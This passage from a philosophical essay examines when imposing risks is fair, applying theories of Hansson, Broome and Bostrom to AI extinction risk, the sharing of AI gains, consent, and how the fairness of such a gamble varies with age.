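| the benefits to her outweigh it, or several people run the same risk under a system that benefits her on balance | People could exchange similar risks but not different ones |
| it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class could take nearly all the benefits and leave the dangerous work to another |
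| it is part of an *equitable* social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | Hansson calls this preliminary |

Hansson uses two factories to explain how people can exchange different risks. One pollutes your neighbourhood and makes something you never use. The other makes something you use and pollutes a distant neighbourhood, where people buy the first factory's product. Both neighbourhoods may gain, although their risks differ. Once Hansson allows such exchanges, he requires that each person get a fair share of the advantages instead of requiring that everyone run the same risk.

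This is a good answer to the problem of paralysis. A driver who kills a pedestrian can say that the pedestrian also gained from living in a society with cars. Nobody in Jackson's village could make a similar claim about the lottery.

One difficulty is deciding how much a "system" includes. If we consider road traffic alone, a recluse who never travels and grows her own food may gain nothing from it, and her objection would be enough to stop it. We can reply that she also benefits from hospitals, courts and the fire brigade. But the more we include, the more easily needless risks pass the test. Suppose a whole society's risk-taking gives everyone 100 units of well-being, and a careless practice that nobody needs takes one unit from each person. The system still benefits everyone and treats them equally. To condemn the practice, we have to add that we could remove it without losing much of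 value, which brings back the question "why anyone?"

It also matters whether we judge advantage by prospects or by results. The pedestrian may have had better prospects in a society with cars, but he has not ended up better off. The philosopher Endörfer suggests compensation as a compromise, because banning highly beneficial activities would mean giving up a great deal. Compensation helps people who are injured more than people who are killed. Hansson also leaves "equitable" undefined. His example of two classes rules out gross exploitation, but he doesn't say how much extra benefit a person should get for running twice the risk.

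### Mixed cases

Few risks are as unavoidable as the one in the lifeboat, or as pointless as the game with the revolvers. Even the lifeboat risk looks more avoidable if we consider the decisions made before the ship sailed. The William Brown's two boats took 51 of the 82 people aboard, and one boat was dangerously full. By the second night, perhaps someone had to die, but a fair draw for seats would not have justified sending the ship to sea with those boats.

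Safer options also have drawbacks. A parent who asked why any child should risk death under Vaccine 2 could get a serious answer, because Vaccine 1 would have left every child in Frick's example with a paralysed leg. Often the only drawback is the expense. By the $10 million standard that United States agencies use, a $1 million repair that would prevent one expected death is well worth making, and a government that refuses to pay for it can't excuse itself by pointing out that everyone used the same bridge. The government would have a better excuse if the repair cost $100 million.

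It also matters who benefits from the risk. Hansson describes a polluting industry in Sweden whose economic advantages to the whole country outweigh the total health risks. The people who live nearby bear all the risks but receive only a small part of the advantages. Spreading the pollution evenly over the country would remove their complaint about being singled out, but it would not give anyone who gained nothing from the industry a reason to accept the pollution.

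The people who gain from a risk are poor judges of whether it is necessary. Baldwin told the jury that Holmes's opinion could not settle whether the killing was necessary, because if sailors could kill passengers whenever they thought it necessary, the passengers, who might outnumber them ten to one, could do the same to the sailors. A company that says it has no safer way to make its product is in a similar position to Holmes. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019), in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, interpret Hansson's approach as including whether people accept a risk and how much influence they have over it.

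Finally, some people can refuse a risk. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a factory. The managers can send a repairman to stop the leak, with a 90 per cent chance that he dies, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 deaths on average, and releasing the gas would cause ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still decline to send him, because it could be unfair to him and infringe his rights. If the repairman volunteers, most of that objection disappears. Drawing lots among the neighbours to choose his replacement would not have the same effect unless they had agreed to take part.

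However, we can't demand actual consent to every risk, or the problem of paralysis returns. People can avoid some risks by themselves. Adults, for example, can buy pasteurised milk. When people can't avoid a risk by themselves, as with traffic or an AI catastrophe, they can consent only through a shared decision about whether to run the risk at all.

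## Is an equally shared AI risk fair if the gains are concentrated?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 10 to 25 per cent in interviews, while their companies continue to develop the technology. Someone who accepts the sufficiency claim, that equal chances are enough to make a risk fair, could argue that nobody can complain of unfairness here. The Swedish industry in Hansson's example pollutes one neighbourhood, but the risk that AI kills everyone gives developers and strangers the same chance of dying. If everyone did die, the outcome would be equal too.

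This may be right about the catastrophe, but it ignores what happens if AI goes well.

### A hundred people and one project

Suppose a hundred people each have 50 units of well-being. Five of them are developers, whose project has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the project succeeds, the developers will each have 200 units and the other 95 people will each have 52.

| Person | No project | Project fails (10%) | Project succeeds (90%) | Expected value of the project |
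|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer | 50 | 0 | 200 | 180 |
| Each other person | 50 | 0 | 52 | 46.8 |

Everyone has the same chance of dying and would lose the same 50 units. But the project is an excellent bet for the developers and a bad one for the other 95 people, who each lose 3.2 units in expectation.

Developers who share a danger will not necessarily be careful with it, and their willingness to run a risk is poor evidence that it is worth running for anyone else. In this example, a developer would be better off in expectation with the project as long as the risk of catastrophe was below 75 per cent, because a quarter of 200 is 50. For everyone else, the limit is about 4 per cent.

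The developers could fix the bargain by sharing their gains. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the others break even if they have 50 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 55.6 units when the project succeeds. This requires transferring about 338 units, or 45 per cent of the developers' total gain of 750. Each developer would then have about 132 units if the project succeeds, for an expected value of about 119.

| Standard | Developers keep everything | Developers transfer 338 |
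|---|---|---|
| Ex ante Pareto | Better for 5 people, worse for 95, so no verdict | As good for 95 people and better for 5, so better overall |
| Ex ante equality | 180 against 46.8 | 119 against 50 |
| Ex post equality, if the project succeeds | 200 against 52 | 132 against 55.6 |
| Broome's claims | A developer gains 75 times as much as anyone else | A developer gains about 15 times as much |

If only equality mattered, having no project would be best, because everyone would have 50. But egalitarians usually also care about the total, so they need a rule that combines the two. The next table gives the equally distributed equivalent of each option under three such rules. It also adds an option in which everyone shares the gains equally and has 59.4 if the project succeeds.

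| Rule | No project | Developers keep everything | Transfer of 338 | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (utilitarian) | 50 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Square roots | 50 | 51.4 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| Gini score | 50 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 53.5 |

These scores are the same ex ante and ex post. Because failure leaves everyone with nothing, each person's expected value is nine-tenths of what she has on success, so the prospects are as unequal as the successful outcome. The dispute over whether to judge people's chances or their outcomes therefore makes no difference here. The verdict depends on how much weight we give to equality, and a moderate egalitarian who takes square roots would approve the project even if the developers kept everything.

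An ex ante contractualist might approve too. Each developer would lose 130 units in expectation if we stopped the project, while nobody else would lose more than 3.2 if it went ahead. Hansson's criterion protects the 95 better, because it requires that they benefit too. The transfer of 338 only just offsets their expected loss, and any smaller transfer would leave them worse off.

Under Broome's theory, we should ask who has a claim to the gains. If people have a claim because they ran the risk, all hundred have equal claims, and each should gain 9.4 units. The developers also did the work, which presumably makes their claims stronger, but it is hard to believe those claims are 75 times as strong. Even the factor of 15 makes the developers' offer look fairer than it is. The others' extra 5.6 units only make up for the danger, so the developers still take the whole net benefit. Since this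 is a created risk, the others can ask why they should accept a chance of death for a project that leaves them no better off on balance.

The hundred people have 5,940 units between them if the project succeeds and 5,000 without it, so if the risk of catastrophe is above about 16 per cent, no way of sharing the gains can make the project a good bet for everyone.

### Does bearing a risk give people a claim?

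The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-authors Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn think an equally shared AI risk is unfair if the gains are concentrated. They imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds a superintelligent machine, she will bear her share of the danger, so fairness requires that she also get a matching share of the benefits. Economists would call her risk an externality of AI development, because it falls on someone who has no part in that development.

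They generalise this into a principle that people who endanger others should compensate them for the risk itself. This matters most when compensation afterwards would be impossible, because the victims would be dead or the culprit could not pay. An AI catastrophe is an extreme case, since nobody would be left to pay or receive anything. Any compensation has to come beforehand, or from the gains if things go well. They also caution that if we charged innovators for every risk and ignored the benefits they bring to others, we would discourage a lot of useful work.

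It isn't clear whether a matching share in the example would be the 5.6 units that offset the risk or the 9.4 that everyone would get from an equal division. But Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give two other reasons for sharing that don't depend on who bears the risk. First, nobody yet knows who will own the most valuable AI, and most people gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer, so almost everyone has reason to want the winnings spread as a kind of insurance. Second, if AI made the world rich enough, sharing would cost relatively little. They imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of its output would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year.

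In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not it endangers them. They appeal to human rights, beneficence, the luck of where people are born, the shared knowledge that inventors draw on, and injustice in the world economy. They admit that some of these arguments are not fully universal. The argument from human rights, for example, seems to stop applying once people's basic needs are met. A claim based on risk does not have this limit, because a rich person can object to being endangered as much as a poor person can.

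The defence of the companies also assumes that exposure is equal, which is true of extinction but not of most harms from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of risk, in which 272 experts could see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. On a five-point scale, the experts rated users of AI and members of the public 4 or 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk. Developers typically got 3 or 4, and companies that provide computing power mostly got 2. The order was nearly reversed for responsibility, with developers of general-purpose AI and governments at 4 or 5 and affected members of the public mostly at 2 or 3.

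Saeri and colleagues describe this as moral hazard, in which the people who could prevent a harm would not bear all of it. The experts also treated an unfair division of the benefits as a danger in itself. They gave "power centralization", which includes unequal benefits, an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 11 per cent if they took practical precautions. These figures are expert judgments rather than observed frequencies. They are also not estimates of extinction risk, because a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion.

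### One person who stands for everyone

Economists who ask how much AI risk is acceptable often use a "representative agent", a single imaginary person who stands for the whole population. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that United States agencies put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth more to each person than the country produces per person in a year. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income every year to reduce the risk from AI, even if we ignore future generations. The best share to spend averages above 8 per cent across his simulations.

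Whether to build the technology at all is a different question. Jones found in 2024 that relatively large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI also lowers the death rate. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner who acts for all humanity would often rather not develop AI that can replace all human labour if the risk can't be reduced to zero. Their result changes only if greater wealth can increase well-being without limit.

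In all these models, the person who runs the risk also receives the average gain. In the example of the hundred people, someone who would have the average of 59.4 units if the project succeeds should accept any risk below about 16 per cent, but 95 of the 100 people should refuse any risk above about 4 per cent. A representative agent can therefore approve a project that is bad for almost everyone. The problem is less serious in deciding how much to spend on safety, because everyone gains from a lower risk of extinction, though it still matters who pays.

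*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) replaces the single agent with several kinds of worker. As AI improves, total output rises, but wages fall for workers whom AI can easily replace, and for a time their losses can exceed the overall gain from growth. The workers who build AI gain the most, and the government has to tax them as well as company profits to leave nobody worse off. The model doesn't include the risk of extinction, which would raise the compensation that the losing workers need.

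### Will the gains spread by themselves?

The best answer to the worked example is that its numbers understate what the other 95 people would gain. People benefit from inventions without owning shares in them. A cheap AI doctor or a new cancer drug might improve the lives of millions of people by far more than it adds to anyone's dividends. If success gave each of the other 95 people 56 units instead of 52, their expected value would be 50.4, and the project would be a good bet for everyone without any transfer.

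*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that companies that adopt AI first gain the most to begin with, but competition and falling costs then spread the benefits to more and more people, as happened with earlier technologies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of the modern three-point seat belt, which Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented in 1959. Volvo let other manufacturers use the design for free, and it has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

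The benefits of a new technology can be withheld from most people for generations. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations. Other doctors adopted forceps only after Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon, demonstrated his own version in 1723. The benefits eventually spread, but too late for anyone who had needed the forceps before then. With AI, people bear the risk while companies are developing the technology, and some may die of other causes before the benefits reach them. How much a person stands to gain or lose also depends on their age.

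The financial gains are very concentrated so far. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, reports that the sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, though its value fell to $1.175 trillion the next day. He quotes an estimate, based on a slightly higher valuation, that seven founders own about 10 per cent of the company and some 5,300 employees own another 17 per cent. The staff gained $430 billion in total, according to Fore (2026) in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*

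Divided among everyone on Earth, that would come to about $50 each. At $10 million a life, $50 compensates a person for a one in 200,000 risk of death, which is tiny compared with the risks that the companies' leaders mention. The $10 million figure suits Americans better than people in poor countries, for whom $50 is worth much more. Even so, adequate compensation to the public for a serious risk will have to come from much larger future gains or from benefits, such as medicine, that don't appear in share prices.

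The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) points out that an AI downturn would also harm people who own no AI shares.

### Sharing the gains on purpose

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies make a binding promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous, for example more than 1 per cent of the world's economic output in a year. A company that signed would never owe more than half of any additional profit. In the worked example, that would allow a transfer of up to 375 units, more than the 338 required.

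Companies might sign because the promise costs little while such profits are unlikely, and because it brings goodwill from the start. It is better to get them to sign early, since a company that already expects a windfall has much more to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss other objections, including that investors might prefer companies that haven't signed and that signing might make companies feel entitled to behave badly in other ways. The clause also shares only money, so a few companies would still decide how to use the technology.

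The clause has two further weaknesses as compensation for risk. First, a company can endanger everyone without ever earning 1 per cent of world output, and it would then owe little or nothing. Second, if the money went wherever it did the most good, it would mostly go to the very poor. That may well be the best use of it, but many of the other people the company had endangered would get nothing.

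Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that develop advanced AI. He compares this with a project owned by the United States government. Even if all Americans had equal stakes, about 96 per cent of the world's people would have none, giving a Gini index of about 0.96. Share ownership worldwide is also very unequal, but its index is probably around 0.90 to 0.92, so his model is somewhat more equal by this measure. Taxes on profits would spread the gains further.

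The obvious objection to the model is that it rewards people for the money they invest, not for the risk they bear. The girl in Azerbaijan has no savings, and even someone who can afford a share has to pay its market price, so the share doesn't compensate them for the risk. Critics also complain that the model rewards founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom answers the first objection by asking what the realistic alternatives are, and adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. He also considers that the gains might be so vast that tiny shares would be enough. If one person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away a thousandth of that wealth, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. But he admits that this scenario may not happen, and may not seem real enough to reassure anyone now.

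Governments could instead give everyone free shares. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls this universal basic capital and describes it as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop. Giving shares away fits the argument from risk better than selling them does, because people would get a stake simply by being exposed to the risk, at least if the scheme covered the whole world.

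Sharing the gains may also reduce the danger. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two rivals may release a dangerous AI early because each fears that the other will win everything. If they agree to split the prize equally, they no longer have that reason to rush, and each can wait until the AI is safer. Their agreement gives the public nothing directly, but in the worked example, cutting the risk from 10 per cent to just under 4 per cent would benefit each of the other 95 people as much as the transfer would.

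### What is a promised share worth?

Suppose the developers promise to hand over the 338 units, but nobody can make them do it. If the others think there is a 50 per cent chance of payment, their expected value is 48.4, still less than 50. The developers would have to double the promise to about 676, most of their gain. If the chance of payment is below 45 per cent, even a promise of the entire 750 isn't enough.

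A promise that developers never mean to keep is like a toss with a two-headed coin, because it gives the others hope without giving them a chance. An honest but unenforceable promise has some value, because it gives the others a claim to the money, and the developers would wrong them by not paying it. But the risk was supposed to be worthwhile because the others would receive 55.6 units, and a claim to the units doesn't guarantee that they will.

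We should not expect a company motivated only by profit to share its gains voluntarily. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers companies that give part of their profits to workers, who spend some of that money on the same industry's products. If there are ten companies and workers spend half of the money this way, a company gets back only five cents for each dollar it shares.

A binding contract such as the Windfall Clause is meant to solve this problem, but a company that owed money under it would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It might find loopholes, win every lawsuit, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the body that distributes the money a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. They concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law will survive.

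Current promises are looser. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new fund, if its stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 per cent for each 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The company owns the fund outright and says it might explore large donations or payments to "specific populations". Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, report that the company counts about 20 per cent of its shares as dedicated to the public good, including earlier commitments. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting, told them that Anthropic's announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". They also describe OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund that would pay returns directly to people.

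In the worked example, 5 per cent of the developers' gain is 37.5 units, about a ninth of what the others need to break even, and 20 per cent is 150. The real proportions could be quite different, particularly if cheap services provide most of the others' benefit. But if a fund's owner chooses who benefits, no particular person can count on a share.

### Who agreed to the bargain?

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks even though he would die too. Häggström says AI companies have asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

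Häggström doesn't conclude that imposing AI risk requires everyone's permission. Individual vetoes would stop technological progress (the problem of paralysis). If only some people's agreement counted, the rest would bear the risk without having consented, which is hardly informed consent in the medical sense. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He saw nothing like this happening in August 2025.

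Voters would also have to decide on a series of risks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he would accept a risk of extinction of up to 2 per cent in exchange for advanced AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because the risks add up. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases.

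By late 2026 Americans were paying much more attention to AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival, and 86 per cent wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 per cent held that view and about eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A similar share wanted the government to protect workers.

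Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and they are hopeful about science but worried about jobs, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found both hope and worry. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), majorities saw risks and fewer people saw benefits. These answers suggest that many people would accept some risk in exchange for AI's benefits, but not on the present terms. However, someone who tells a pollster that she hopes for new medicines hasn't agreed to a 10 per cent risk of death.

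An election would be better evidence of consent, but it wouldn't guarantee a fair bargain. If the hundred people voted, they would reject the project by 95 to 5 unless the developers shared their gains. Now suppose success would give 60 people 70 units each and leave the other 40 with 50. The expected values are 63 and 45, so the project would win by 60 votes to 40, although it is a bad bet for the minority. The minority would still need a transfer, and so would people with no vote. About 96 per cent of the world's population, including the girl in Azerbaijan, live outside the United States and would have no vote in an American election.

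## Is the same extinction risk an equal burden at every age?

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone on the same day, Bob, who is 75, would have had 55 more years of life than Ann, who is 20. He would also lose less by dying, and he might have more to gain if the technology worked. So even if developers shared their profits fairly, a gamble that gave everyone the same chance of death could be worth taking for Bob but not for Ann.

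### Where the gamble breaks even

Suppose Ann can expect 60 more years and Bob ten, and that successful AI would add 20 years to each of their lives. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, each of them can expect (1 − x) times the years they would have after success. That equals what they have now when

x = 1 − (years left without AI ÷ years left if AI succeeds).

A person's break-even risk is the risk at which a launch would leave their expected years of life unchanged. Ann's is 1 − 60/80, or 25 per cent, and Bob's is 1 − 10/30, or about 67 per cent. If the risk is 40 per cent, Ann can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 years and loses 12, while Bob can expect 0.6 × 30 = 18 years and gains eight. They could agree on all the facts and still disagree about any launch with a risk between 25 and 67 per cent.

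Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the same reasoning to argue that people now alive could gain from launching superintelligence even if it were very dangerous. He compares building it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The operation may kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill her soon anyway. Without superintelligence, he points out, everyone now alive will die too, and about 170,000 people die every day.

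The analogy accurately reflects the dangers of doing nothing, but a surgeon normally operates on one patient, who can refuse. A launch would be like operating on everyone in the hospital at once, including visitors like Ann.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. The table also applies his formulas to Ann and Bob. In the last column, each year of life counts 3 per cent less than the year before, a discount rate he uses in later versions of the model.

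| Years left without AI | Success adds 20 years | Success gives 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (Ann) | 25% | 96% | 34% |
| 40 (average) | 33% | 97% | 44% |
| 10 (Bob) | 67% | 99% | 76% |

If success brings more than a thousand years, age hardly matters, because both Ann and Bob would give up very little by comparison. Age does matter if the gain is modest or if people care less about the distant future. People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom notes that few of us would accept a coin toss that would either double our remaining years or kill us at once. With the curve he takes from health economics, the break-even risks in the first column fall to about 19 per cent for Ann and 56 per cent for Bob.

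Forecasts of the actual risk cover much of this range. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts the median forecast of human extinction at around 5 per cent, which would make the gamble worthwhile for everyone in the table. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher estimates from people who have worked at the leading companies. Geoffrey Irving's is about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams's is 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. At 50 per cent, Ann should refuse unless success would add more than 60 years to her life. If she discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, she should refuse even if success would add 1,400 years. At 70 per cent, even Bob should refuse if he would gain only 20 years.

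### Launching now, later or never

On the model's assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom denied that this makes such a high risk "acceptable". He also conceded that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point.

The threshold also compares launching immediately with never launching. If safety research is making AI less dangerous, waiting is a third option. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting helps a person as long as the yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe is larger than her chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. The next table applies his formula to people with different numbers of years left to live. It assumes that success gives 1,400 years of life and that research removes a tenth of the remaining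 risk each year.

| Years left without AI | Best wait if the risk is now 20% | Best wait if it is now 50% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (Ann) | 4 years | 13 years | 13% |
| 40 (average) | 8 months | 9 years | 19% |
| 10 (Bob) | None | 4 months | 48% |

Ann and Bob had almost the same break-even risk when the alternative was never to launch. When they can wait instead, their break-even risks are far apart again, because Ann will probably live to see a safer launch and Bob may not. The model simplifies ageing by assuming that each person's chance of death stays the same from year to year, but a more realistic version would presumably keep their break-even risks in the same order.

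At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die during each year of waiting, or roughly 0.8 per cent of everyone alive. If we count only the lives of existing people, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research will go fastest just after developers have a complete system to study. In these models, the best policy is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deployment.

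Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more. He worried that safer AI might therefore encourage selfish developers to take gambles they would otherwise refuse.

### The old, the sick and the poor

Like Bob, people who are ill or poor may have reason to hurry. If a 20-year-old has an illness that will kill her in two years and success would add 20 years to her life, her break-even risk is 1 − 2/22, or 91 per cent. Poverty also raises the break-even risk if AI would make life better as well as longer. Bostrom multiplies years by their quality, so someone who has 40 years left and would gain 20 breaks even at 33 per cent if life stays as good as it is, at 67 per cent if it becomes twice as good, and at 93 per cent if it becomes ten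 times as good.

He concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. Since these people are badly off, a prioritarian should favour an earlier date than a utilitarian would. Poor countries have younger populations, but he argues that shorter lives there outweigh the difference in age, so people still have fewer years left on average than in rich countries. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, though the gap in average years remaining is smaller.

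This argument relies on the treatments reaching the people who need them. Suppose they take 15 years to reach Bob. If his chance of death is the same every year, he has only a 22 per cent chance of living that long, and his break-even risk falls from 67 per cent to about 31 per cent. Ann's falls only from 25 per cent to 21 per cent. The poor may have to wait longest. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400. Average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and nobody else would have any reason to accept the risk for the sake of a longer life.

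### Four ways of counting age

Before we can give priority to the worse off, we have to decide whether Ann or Bob is worse off. Bostrom considers four answers.

| What makes a person well off | Who is worse off? | Effect of priority on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | Bob (10 against 60) | Earlier |
| Years already lived | Ann (20 against 75) | Later |
| Total years | Ann, slightly (80 against 85) | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
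| A "full cup" of about 70 years | Ann, who has had only 20 of them | Much later |

Whether we count years left or total years can reverse a verdict. Take the launch with a 40 per cent risk, which shortens Ann's expected life by 12 years and lengthens Bob's by eight, and suppose we add up the square roots of people's expected years, as an ex ante egalitarian might. If we count only years left, the launch raises the score from 10.9 to 11.2. If we count total years, it lowers the score from 18.2 to 17.9. An ex post rule that uses the equally distributed equivalent gives the same two verdicts, so deciding whether to equalise chances or outcomes doesn't settle this case.

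Counting years left has some appeal, since being close to death is a misfortune. But it implies that a 90-year-old with five years left is worse off than a 20-year-old with six. Most people would find the 20-year-old's situation much sadder, and the obvious reason is that she will have had so little life.

That reason might lead us to count years already lived. Bostrom argues against this with the case of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who have the same genetic condition. Both will die at 30 without a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived fewer years. Either their claims are equal or, if years left matter, the 20-year-old's is stronger because the 20-year-old has fewer left.

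He seems right about this case, and counting total years explains why, since both patients will live to 30 without the therapy and to 50 with it. But the young may still have stronger claims in other cases. Suppose both patients would die today without the therapy, one at 10 and the other at 20. Counting total years, the 10-year-old then has the stronger claim, and most people would probably agree. An AI catastrophe is more like this second case, because it would end everyone's life at whatever age they had reached.

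Total years is therefore the best of the first three measures, but it is hard to say whom it favours. Bob's expected total is higher than Ann's because he has already survived everything that kills people before 75. But Ann's 80 years leaves out future progress in ordinary medicine. Bostrom thinks that if we include it, total life expectancy in rich countries is lowest for people of about 80, and higher for the young and the very oldest. A prioritarian would then give somewhat less weight to the young. In poor countries high infant mortality complicates the pattern, and Bostrom reaches no verdict. These differences are mostly years rather than decades, so they can't justify a large difference in weight. By contrast, a 20-year-old who is dying has a much stronger case for priority than a typical 80-year-old.

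### Has a person of seventy had enough?

According to the full cup view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer doesn't make a person significantly better off. If that is right, Bob has almost nothing to lose from a catastrophe and little to gain from a longer life, while Ann could lose 50 years that matter. A better quality of life might still give both of them some reason to accept a risk.

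Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. Successful AI is supposed to remove both. Even now, old people often value their remaining time highly. He cites Tsevat and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month.

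This is a convincing reply to anyone who says that more life would do Bob no good. It doesn't answer the "fair innings" argument, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote and associates with the philosopher John Harris and the economist Alan Williams. On that view, someone who dies before reaching a normal age misses out on her fair share of life, so people who haven't reached that age should have priority for health care over people who have. We can accept that Bob would love another 20 years and still think that Ann should first have the chance to reach 70.

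Bostrom observes that if it became normal to live to 500, the fair share of years would presumably rise too, and Bob would be as far short of it as almost everyone else. But that lifespan would become normal only after a successful launch. It seems odd to use it to justify the gamble that might bring it about, when the people who could lose a normal lifespan by today's standard are the young.

Even so, the fair innings argument does not rule out every risk to the young, because some of them will die early without AI. Suppose Ann has an 80 per cent chance of reaching 70. If AI were launched successfully, her chance would be about 96 per cent at the death rate Bostrom assumes. A launch therefore improves her chance of a fair innings if the risk of extinction is below about 17 per cent. She should still wait for a safer launch if she could. A child who is already ill would have reason to accept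 a much higher risk.

### Children, descendants and consent

Most people also care how long others live. An old man may want a later launch for his granddaughter's sake, and she may want an earlier one for his. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, but in the example they don't. If Bob cares about Ann's years more than two-thirds as much as his own, her loss of 12 years outweighs his gain of eight, and he will oppose the launch. Ann would support it only if she cared about Bob's years more than one and a half times as much as her own. Caring about each other moves both of them towards whatever is best for the two of them in total, which here means not launching.

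Bostrom's model counts only people who are already alive. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that a sum of healthy years leaves out other things these people want, including that their children be happy, that the world not end, and that they live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral perspective implies, without endorsing it as the whole truth, and that he had set aside the wish for humanity to continue, which future work might address.

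That omission greatly affects the results. One commenter recalculated the timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

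Another commenter compared a launch that has a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone with a policy that is certain to kill a random 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Each person's prospects are the same in both cases, so the simple model rates them equally. The commenter thought the policy horrible and the launch even worse, because the launch would probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom answered that there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to progress, and that some egalitarians object to the policy's unequal outcome. The model leaves out both considerations.

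Several commenters questioned the assumption that only superintelligence could greatly extend life. Bostrom's paper finds that a breakthrough in ordinary medicine could justify a much longer wait, but it doesn't estimate how likely one is. That likelihood matters more to Ann than to Bob. If she can expect a treatment for ageing in 30 years that would give her 100 more years in all, a launch that added another 20 would be a bad bet for her at any risk above 17 per cent. Bob probably wouldn't live to benefit from the treatment, so his break-even risk would hardly change. Other people may not want a very long life.

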